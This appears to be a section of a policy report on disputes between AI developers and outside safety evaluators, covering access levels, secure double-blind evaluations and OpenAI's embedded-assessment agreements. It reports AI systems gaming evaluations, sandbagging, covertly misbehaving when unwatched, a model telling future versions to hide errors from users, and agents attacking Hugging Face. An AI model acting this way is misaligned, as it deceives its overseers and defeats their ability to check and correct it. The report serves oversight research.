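The Commission could combine the two approaches. A developer would submit its test design to the AI Office before testing a model, and the office would have a few weeks to comment. If the office accepted the design, the Commission would agree not to fine the developer for using it, provided the developer had disclosed everything relevant. The Commission could still run its own tests and demand more safeguards. This would give the developer some protection if standards changed, without requiring the Commission to treat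 a pass on an outdated test as proof that the model is safe.

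## How do secrecy and unequal information obstruct agreement?

In the hypothetical laboratory test, the critic suspects that the developer gave its novices a poor setup. The developer has found a better one but keeps it confidential. The critic then proposes a harder proxy task but won't describe it in advance, because the developer could train the model on it. Each has a decent reason for withholding information, but they never discuss the threshold as a result. Economists call this situation, in which one side knows facts about the model or the test that the other cannot check, an information asymmetry.

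### Secrets on both sides

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying and try to train away its safeguards. Developers also protect their training data and methods, and the code that runs the model.

Evaluators hide their questions so that developers do not train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. Leaks can distort a safety evaluation in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to biology questions looks more dangerous than it is. But a developer that knows the questions could train its model to fail them, or to behave safely only on those tasks, as *Flexible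 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

An evaluator normally tests a commercial model by sending questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. The developer can promise not to keep a copy of the questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. If the developer handed over the model's weights instead, it would have to trust the evaluator not to leak them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

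### Three reasons for withholding information

Commercial secrecy keeps useful knowledge from competitors. In the laboratory test, it could also prevent the critic from learning which prompts and tools the developer had tried. Without that information, the critic could not judge the elicitation.

For security reasons, ISED advises evaluators not to publish working methods for defeating safeguards or detailed questions and answers about weapons. A critic may then be unable to tell whether a harmless proxy task resembles the dangerous task it replaces. ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, possibly with some artificial examples. This would help the critic judge the general approach, but not whether a particular step was missing.

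A developer may withhold information for legal reasons, such as contracts, privacy and the fear of being sued. It may have promised the novices that nobody outside the company would read their conversations with the model. It may also worry that a critic who sees its training data will find copyrighted books in it. The critic then cannot check whether the novices used the model properly or whether the training data included the test.

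Each reason for withholding material calls for a different response. A confidentiality agreement may satisfy the commercial concern, but the developer might still need a security-cleared reader for the hazardous material and the novices' consent to share their conversations. A developer can also cite security to avoid embarrassment. The two sides could agree that the developer will give a reason for each item it withholds, and that someone both trust will check a sample.

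Governments also withhold information about AI testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* discusses an August report that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. The public would not learn which companies the framework covered or what criteria the evaluators used. The commentary accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but argues that they have no reason to hide the criteria. Keeping the criteria secret prevents critics from identifying specific problems with them.

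### What each grade of access lets a critic test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several grades of access to a model. The table applies them to objections a critic might raise.

| Grade | What the critic gets | Objections the critic can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | The questions were too narrow, or better prompts would have raised the score |
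| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | An attack guided by this information would defeat the safeguards |
| White-box | Sees the weights and internal activity, and can train the model further | Safety training hid an ability without removing it, or the model recognises tests without saying so |
| Outside-the-box | Gets documents, code, training data and internal test results, and perhaps help from staff | The developer trained on the test, left out unfavourable trials or chose its threshold after seeing the data |

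With black-box access, a critic can prove that a model sometimes fails but cannot try every input to prove that it never does. White-box access can provide stronger evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may change its answers to please liberal or conservative users. A critic with black-box access can only collect examples, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs when a user reveals their politics. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers this way. These methods are imperfect, so the two sides might still disagree about what the results show.

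A critic may suspect that the developer tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests. Retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples could settle the dispute by showing what it can do without its safeguards. Researchers have used this method to undo some models' safeguards almost entirely.

Even with white-box access, a critic would need the developer's records to discover that the developer had run the laboratory test three times and published the most reassuring result. Records can also save time, because a critic who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on what it has not tested.

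A developer can allow white-box tests without giving away the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but cannot copy the model. In their comparison, this allows every test that full white-box access does. Designing a system that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing as the minimum. Such testing shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. The laboratory test mainly asks what novices achieve with the model, and a critic could investigate much of that with black-box access and enough volunteers. Black-box testing is much weaker for finding out whether a model hides its goals. The parties should therefore choose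 the level of access that suits the objection.

### Apollo's case for looking inside the model and its training

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that ordinary access was no longer enough to test for deception, because models increasingly recognise evaluations. The paper, written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have edited the reasoning.

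Reading a model's reasoning may also fail to show whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, test versions with fewer safeguards, and be able to train the model further. It also proposes giving them whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they do not need it or that another method works as well. This would help in a dispute because a developer that relied on internal evidence would have to justify hiding it from the people checking its conclusion.

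Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, goes further. A model with dangerous goals could pass every test of the finished version if it misbehaved only when it was safe to do so and nobody could follow its reasoning. Earlier versions of the same model might have been less careful. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks such goals may well be easier to detect during training. It proposes three kinds of review:

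- Evaluators test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- Evaluators inspect the training examples, the practice tasks and how the developer rewarded the model's attempts.
- The developer gives evaluators a record of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about each.

The record matters because decisions that are each reasonable can together have a bad result. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer examples, the effect may be much like penalising the reasoning directly, the problem METR raised with Anthropic in 2025. With a record made at the time, METR could have checked the company's answers.

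Apollo's distinction between diffuse and concentrated secrets helps explain why developers will most resist reviews that reveal new training methods. Training data is a diffuse secret, valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the review on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. A new training method is a concentrated secret, which a reviewer could pass on in a sentence. A developer can make the reviewer sign a confidentiality agreement, but the reviewer will still know the method after the review ends.

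These are proposals, and Apollo has an interest in persuading developers to accept them because it hopes to carry out such assessments itself. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows the right way to test for this kind of deception during training. Developers are reluctant to share sensitive data with evaluators who lack a proven method, and the evaluators cannot develop one without the data. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behaved very differently. The work could proceed alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

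### Will silence expose unsafe companies?

One argument against forcing companies to disclose more is that a company with a safe model will want to prove it, so the public can assume the worst about a company that says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose many developers have models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its score and can prove it for free, and customers value each model at the score they expect it to have. If nobody published, customers would expect each model to score 50, the average, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until every developer with a score above zero had published.

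But disclosure has a cost. A developer may reveal useful methods to competitors, spend staff time on security checks or delay a release. Call this cost *c*, measured in the same units as the score, and suppose that everyone below a score of *t* stays silent. Customers value the silent developers at their average, *t*/2. A developer with a score of exactly *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. At the dividing line the two are equal, so:

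*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Average score of the silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The bottom fifth | 10 |
| 30 | The bottom three-fifths | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

If publishing reduces a developer's value by 30, a developer with a score of 55 would keep only 25, so it does better by staying silent and accepting a value of 30. Customers cannot distinguish it from a developer with a score of 5. A critic who took its silence as proof of danger would be wrong. Reducing the loss from 30 to 10 would persuade every developer with a score between 20 and 60 to publish, which is a good reason to look for safer ways to disclose.

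The argument also fails when customers cannot verify the claims. A developer that scored 20 can then claim 90 as easily as one that did score 90, so customers will ignore both claims and assume 50. Many important safety claims are hard to verify. To prove that no checkpoint pursued a dangerous goal, for example, a developer would have to reveal confidential training records.

Some developers may not know their own score. Suppose that half have not run the test and that customers cannot tell which half. Even if disclosure is free, a developer that scored below about 41 will do better by withholding its score, because customers may think it has not run the test. A rule that developers must list every test they ran would let customers know which developers have a score, without making developers publish confidential details.

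Finally, customers have to care about the score. A business buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to bioterrorists. Insurers may care more. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, expects insurers and large corporate customers to start requiring independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If they do, withholding scores will cost developers more money.

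### Sealed questions

Evaluators can keep some or all of their questions private. ISED recommends comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions, since a much higher public score suggests the model has seen the public ones before. Evaluators have not agreed on how much to withhold. According to ISED, they need to withhold a large proportion, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

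A developer can still see sealed test questions if its servers receive them. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) warns that someone who takes a secret test many times can also learn about it by comparing the scores of different versions. Evaluators should therefore limit attempts and regularly replace the questions.

A developer also cannot easily challenge secret questions, such as those in DualChem. If the critic in the laboratory dispute wrote a secret quiz on the missing step, an independent biologist could check it before anyone used it. The critic could publish the questions after retiring them so the developer could find mistakes, though perhaps too late for the release.

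### Proof that nobody changed the design

A developer can prove that it fixed a design in advance without revealing it at the time. It writes down the tasks, the scoring and the threshold, and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the developer has altered even one digit of the threshold, the strings will not match. The developer should add random text to the file so that a critic can't work out the threshold early by trying every number from 1 to 100.

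A cryptographic commitment would suit a case like OpenAI's gpt-oss review, in which the company told METR that it had preregistered thresholds but did not reveal them. If OpenAI had published a commitment, it could have revealed the thresholds later and proved that it had set them in advance.

A commitment does not show that the threshold was sensible or that the developer followed the design. A developer could publish ten commitments to ten designs and later reveal only the one that gave the best result, or reveal none. The agreement should therefore allow only one numbered commitment per test, set a date for opening it, and give a copy of the file to a neutral person in case the developer refuses to open it.

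### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read them. Trask and colleagues use one to run what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave.
2. The chip signs a record of the software that is running. Each party checks that it is the software they agreed on.
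3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Both also upload the code they need.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both approve.
5. The enclave sends the results to whichever party they agreed should have them.

The code itself may contain secrets. Each party can hide parts of it if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

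UK AISI and Anthropic rehearsed this approach in 2024 with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions, so neither side risked a real secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Anthropic could see AISI's evaluation code, and AISI could see how the model was built but not its weights.

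In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced pilots of double-blind evaluations of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it on MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

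The pilots improved on the 2024 rehearsal, but AVERI still had to trust Google in some respects. Google could not remove all the proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not confirm every part was safe. Google's services also signed and verified the record of what was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them. Here the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model, so a suspicious critic would want a different provider or an independent verifier.

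The method may also be hard to use at scale. The AVERI pilot ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines working together. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power. These researchers work for organisations that took part in the pilots, so an outside attempt to break the system would be useful evidence.

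An enclave mainly settles whether the questions leaked. A developer and a critic can still disagree about whether the questions were fair and whether the harness was strong enough. The critic would also need proof that the model in the enclave was the one customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes special chips that could provide that proof.

Another proposal is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* examined two such schemes and found that both let the developer see the whole audit. The schemes would protect the model's weights but not the evaluator's questions.

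### Reviewers who see the evidence and publish their reasons

Some evidence has to be read by a person, and Casper and colleagues suggest letting reviewers do this in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also handle companies' secrets, under contracts and professional rules with penalties for leaks. Developers worry that reviewers will take secrets to competitors, but Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

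A developer may still object to a particular request. It could safely show a reviewer a small sample of a model's weights, but some less obvious measurements might let the reviewer reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer be able to object and that someone else decide. The decision-maker would need to understand both the security risk and why the reviewer wanted the information.

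If the reviewer publishes only a conclusion, the critic has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. Publishing the reasons as well gives the critic something to check. In the laboratory dispute, a reviewer could report that the developer had run three trials, that the published trial showed neither the largest nor the smallest gap, and that the reviewer had read every participant's scores but had not seen the training data. The critic would learn that the developer had not picked its best result to publish, but that the model might have been trained on the test.

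### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A critic who has no agreement with a developer can still test its public product, but may risk a lawsuit or a closed account for breaking the terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers who test in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for more legal and technical protection of this kind. It also noted that software companies already had established channels for reporting faults and often paid people who found them.

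Defining good faith is the hard part, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants the weapon. To show good faith, the researcher could register the project beforehand with a university or a neutral organisation, agree not to publish dangerous answers, and give the developer a fixed time to respond before publication. But a developer's promise binds only that developer, so a researcher who might break a law would also need protection from prosecution.

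A safe harbour would help critics who cannot get a contract or do not want one. In the laboratory dispute, the critic could recruit novices, give them the public version of the model and publish the results without asking the developer. But the critic would test the model with its usual safeguards on, and the developer could still withhold the records of its own trial.

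## How do agreements with embedded evaluators handle disagreement?

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can read records that other critics would have to ask for. The evaluator and the developer can still disagree about which records it may read, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms Transluce has published, it can take a complaint to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. It can also tell the public what OpenAI refused. But under those terms, nobody outside OpenAI and the Foundation decides the dispute.

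### From a pledge to four agreements

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace the development of their most powerful models, starting with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar commitment, and METR has since arranged such access at Anthropic.

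Later in September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is less than Altman promised. OpenAI could let an outsider test one safeguard for two weeks and say that it had kept the accord, even though the outsider would not have had anything like an employee's access.

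Altman's phrase also needed a definition, since employees in different jobs have very different access. METR offered one in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports METR's view that outside experts should ideally see as much of a company's code and computing systems as its own staff working on the same kind of problem. That would cover training code and simulation tools. This standard is practical because the two sides can settle many arguments by checking what the developer's own researchers used.

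By then OpenAI had published a different standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that it contained four areas of work and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as safety cases (a developer's arguments that a model is safe to train, use or release), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misbehaviour. Another principle is that access should be in proportion to the task, within legal, security and intellectual property limits.

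Employee-like access would require OpenAI to justify refusing a record that its own researchers could open, whereas proportionate access requires the evaluator to justify asking for it. This difference matters most when evaluators do not know which records exist. Apollo had argued in May that the burden of justification should fall on the developer.

### Testing what the developer claims

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

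Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Many of its principles come from auditing in other high-risk industries. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if developers give the evaluators' findings little weight.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess a slightly reworded version of these claims.

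| Apollo's proposal, October | Pilot with OpenAI, November | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert | The same | Training rewarded attempts that involved subversion |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model tries to disable oversight in a test |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | The same | One confirmed attempt |
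| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Subversive reasoning would be detectable | Known examples that monitors or readers cannot recognise |

The changes may be only editing, but they could matter in a dispute. If a model writes out a plan to deceive its developer and nobody reads it, the plan was detectable but not detected. Similarly, a test may fail to bring out a tendency that the model has. OpenAI and Apollo should agree on which version they mean before Apollo reports.

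They should also agree on what counts as subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. As training went on, models could increasingly put what the grader seemed to reward ahead of users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI could argue that pleasing a grader is an ordinary training fault. A critic could reply that a model that has learned to put its grader first may also learn to deceive the people who check it.

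UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives a more troubling example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo would have good reason to count this as subversion, since the model was trying to influence its successors, but OpenAI might say that the instructions concerned users, not the company's controls.

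The claim about internal use is easy to disprove and hard to confirm. Suppose staff have had a million conversations with a model, and Apollo reads 3,000 at random and finds no subversion. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number checked, or one in 1,000, so up to 1,000 of the million conversations could be subversive. Apollo could search all of them with an automated monitor, but then its conclusion would depend on whether the monitor recognises subversive reasoning. If the claim about detection fails, finding nothing in the records only weakly supports the claim about internal use.

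Testing stated claims gives the two sides something precise to disagree about. It also lets the evaluator report partial results honestly, by calling one claim supported and saying that it could not assess another. But this approach can miss a problem that no claim covers. Anthropic's faulty biological weapons filters, for example, had nothing to do with a model's hidden goals, so testing claims about those goals could have missed them. Evaluators also need some freedom to look for problems that nobody has named.

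### What each organisation will examine

OpenAI gave the four organisations different tasks. The table draws on the organisations' own accounts and on OpenAI's announcement, which the AI commentator thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people assess the four claims over four months | OpenAI and Apollo agree on the models and periods |
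| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studies models' internal workings to find and correct faults during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom over method. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one training run, using the access and resources agreed with OpenAI. It can examine saved versions of the model, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. OpenAI expects it to look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR does not need to persuade OpenAI that each experiment is worthwhile, which removes a common cause of argument.

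But the assessment is narrower than the wide survey of misalignment that METR proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, on its monitoring, but only if they can agree on the scope. OpenAI can keep using its monitors until they agree, so METR has more reason to give way.

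More time inside OpenAI should still help METR, because investigators could check more of the evidence themselves. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

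Goodfire has a different role, specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may be very useful, since a developer can correct a fault sooner if someone finds it during training. But a critic should not treat Goodfire's work as an independent check on OpenAI's safety claims unless Goodfire publishes enough for others to judge them.

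None of the four tasks tests chemical, biological or hacking ability, so this first phase does not cover a dispute like the one over the invented laboratory test. The tasks also will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's most important job.

### When an employee tells the evaluator something

Documents rarely record everything an organisation knows, so evaluators want to talk to the people who did the work. Apollo's agreement lets it speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

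Apollo also cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In the laboratory test, an engineer might tell the evaluator over lunch that the developer had run the trial three times and published the most reassuring result. If the developer confirmed this, the evaluator could publish it as the company's statement. If the developer declined, the evaluator could look for three sets of participants' scores and publish what it found. If those scores were off limits, the evaluator could report only that the developer had declined to confirm a statement and that the evaluator did not know whether the published trial was typical.

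This rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and the engineer might have counted a rehearsal as a trial. Formal confirmation also makes the company responsible for the statement and spares the evaluator an argument about who said what. But a company can delay or prevent publication of something true by neither confirming it nor supplying the records.

Readers will also struggle to interpret a refusal. Suppose an evaluator asks a developer to confirm 20 true statements, of which 16 are harmless and four are embarrassing. The developer declines to confirm four of the harmless ones to protect confidential methods, and three of the embarrassing ones to protect its reputation. Three of the seven refusals hide something embarrassing. If the developer had declined only one harmless statement, three of its four refusals would. Evaluators should publish how many statements they asked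 the developer to confirm and how many it refused, with the general subject of each. Someone both sides trust could then check a few of the refusals.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they may discourage other employees from helping evaluators.

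The three researchers have since accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already made a public commitment, "nobody had a good answer," he wrote.

These statements are evidence about the negotiations but do not show whether the dismissals were fair. A company may reasonably discipline someone who gives away its secrets. But employees who do not know exactly what they are allowed to say will probably say less than they could. OpenAI could give employees a written list of the subjects they may discuss with each evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. The list would also protect the company, because nobody could claim to have misunderstood the rules.

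### Who can overrule OpenAI?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains what happens when the two sides disagree about access, redactions or other conditions:

1. Transluce raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI.
2. If that fails, the matter can go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
3. If Transluce is still dissatisfied, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

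Transluce calls the committee an independent oversight body. Its members probably have less reason than the executives to worry about a release date, and they will receive Transluce's unredacted report. This makes the committee a better judge of a redaction than the team that asked for it. But it belongs to the organisation that oversees OpenAI, so it is not neutral in the way a mediator or adjudicator is.

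An embedded evaluator that loses a dispute with the developer can accept the decision, complain in public or leave. It has agreed to the developer's terms and may have no grounds to sue, whereas a drug company can go to court if its appeals inside the FDA fail, as Amarin did.

Transluce's strongest remedy is to complain publicly. It can ask OpenAI for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A developer that knows its refusals will become public has a reason to refuse less often. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot.

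Publicity works slowly, however. If Transluce asks in its second week for the results of an unfavourable test and each step of an appeal takes a week, half the pilot will pass before Transluce gets a final answer. It may then have too little time to study the results. The contract could set a two-day limit for each step and extend the pilot whenever OpenAI takes longer.

OpenAI could also let someone outside the company rule on particular requests, as businesses do with expert determination. For example, a security specialist could decide whether an evaluator can safely see a file on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI might, with some justification, refuse to let an outsider order it to reveal a valuable training method, since it could not make the method secret again if the outsider was wrong. It would risk much less by letting the outsider make a recommendation, which it could reject as long as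 it published its reasons.

### Redactions and unreleased models

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Apollo has a more specific protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This distinction will be hard to apply, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding is usually confidential too. If Apollo planted 40 subversive plans in a set of transcripts and OpenAI's monitor missed 12, OpenAI could argue that the figures would help an attacker and ask for their removal. Readers would then know that the monitor had missed some plans,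 but not whether it had missed one in 40 or almost one in three.

The two sides could agree on a fallback for such cases. Apollo might publish a range, such as "between a quarter and a half", and use a confidential appendix to list the types of plan that the monitor missed. An attacker would learn little from the range, and readers could still see that the fault was serious.

OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before publication also needs limits. If an evaluator has found a way round a safeguard, publishing it immediately could help criminals. Reporting that a test had too few participants carries no such danger. Even when a delay is reasonable, the final report should describe the fault as the evaluator found it, as METR did in the original version of its review of Anthropic's risk report.

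Transluce accepted a much broader restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of them but cannot publish any results about it. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the rule, since competitors would like to know what it is developing. But Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell the board's committee but not the public or a rival developer with a similar model.

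Delaying publication would be better than banning it completely. The agreement could let Transluce publish its findings once OpenAI releases the model, or after six months if OpenAI does not release it. If Transluce found a serious danger, it could immediately inform a government body such as UK AISI under a confidentiality agreement. This would also let someone outside OpenAI question the company's response.

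### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

OpenAI chose all four organisations and can reject individual Transluce staff. Transluce says the company can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, and an evaluator would also want to know about a colleague's conflicts. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. A developer could still use a vague security concern to exclude a well-informed critic. It could reduce that risk by giving its reasons in writing and letting the evaluator appeal.

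OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs for the pilot and supplies devices and a workspace, but it does not pay Transluce, which removes one incentive to please the company. Another incentive remains because the two organisations intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. It would last about eight weeks and give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Transluce might therefore worry that it would lose the chance of this access if its January report were harsh.

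OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers would still want to know about any further offer. OpenAI's announcement includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could cover evaluators who want to work for companies they have just assessed.

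A developer's choice of evaluator can affect the result even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose three organisations use different methods, and their chances of noticing a certain flaw are 20%, 50% and 80%. Picking one at random gives a 50% chance of finding the flaw, but a developer that prefers the least troublesome organisation may pick the one with a 20% chance. If the other two work separately on the same claim, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 90%.

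OpenAI has arranged little duplication of this kind. METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour during training, but they will investigate different questions and may not see the same records. For the most important claims, it would be worth paying for two separate assessments and comparing the results. The independent clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed could choose and fund the second evaluator.

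Little so far suggests that OpenAI chose organisations that would keep quiet. Thezvi considers all four good choices. Transluce criticised the limits on its own access in the post that announced the pilot, and Apollo went further in December.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four organisations had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI's own descriptions support her second point, since they mention discussions with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. She also pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

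Von Arx thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Reading employees' Slack messages could do the same. A formal safety case gives the argument the company settled on, while the messages may show who disagreed and which results worried them. The messages also contain personal remarks and unrelated business secrets, so a developer has good reason not to give evaluators access to all of them. The developer could let evaluators search the channels used by the relevant research teams and have someone remove private material.

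OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to talk to more employees.

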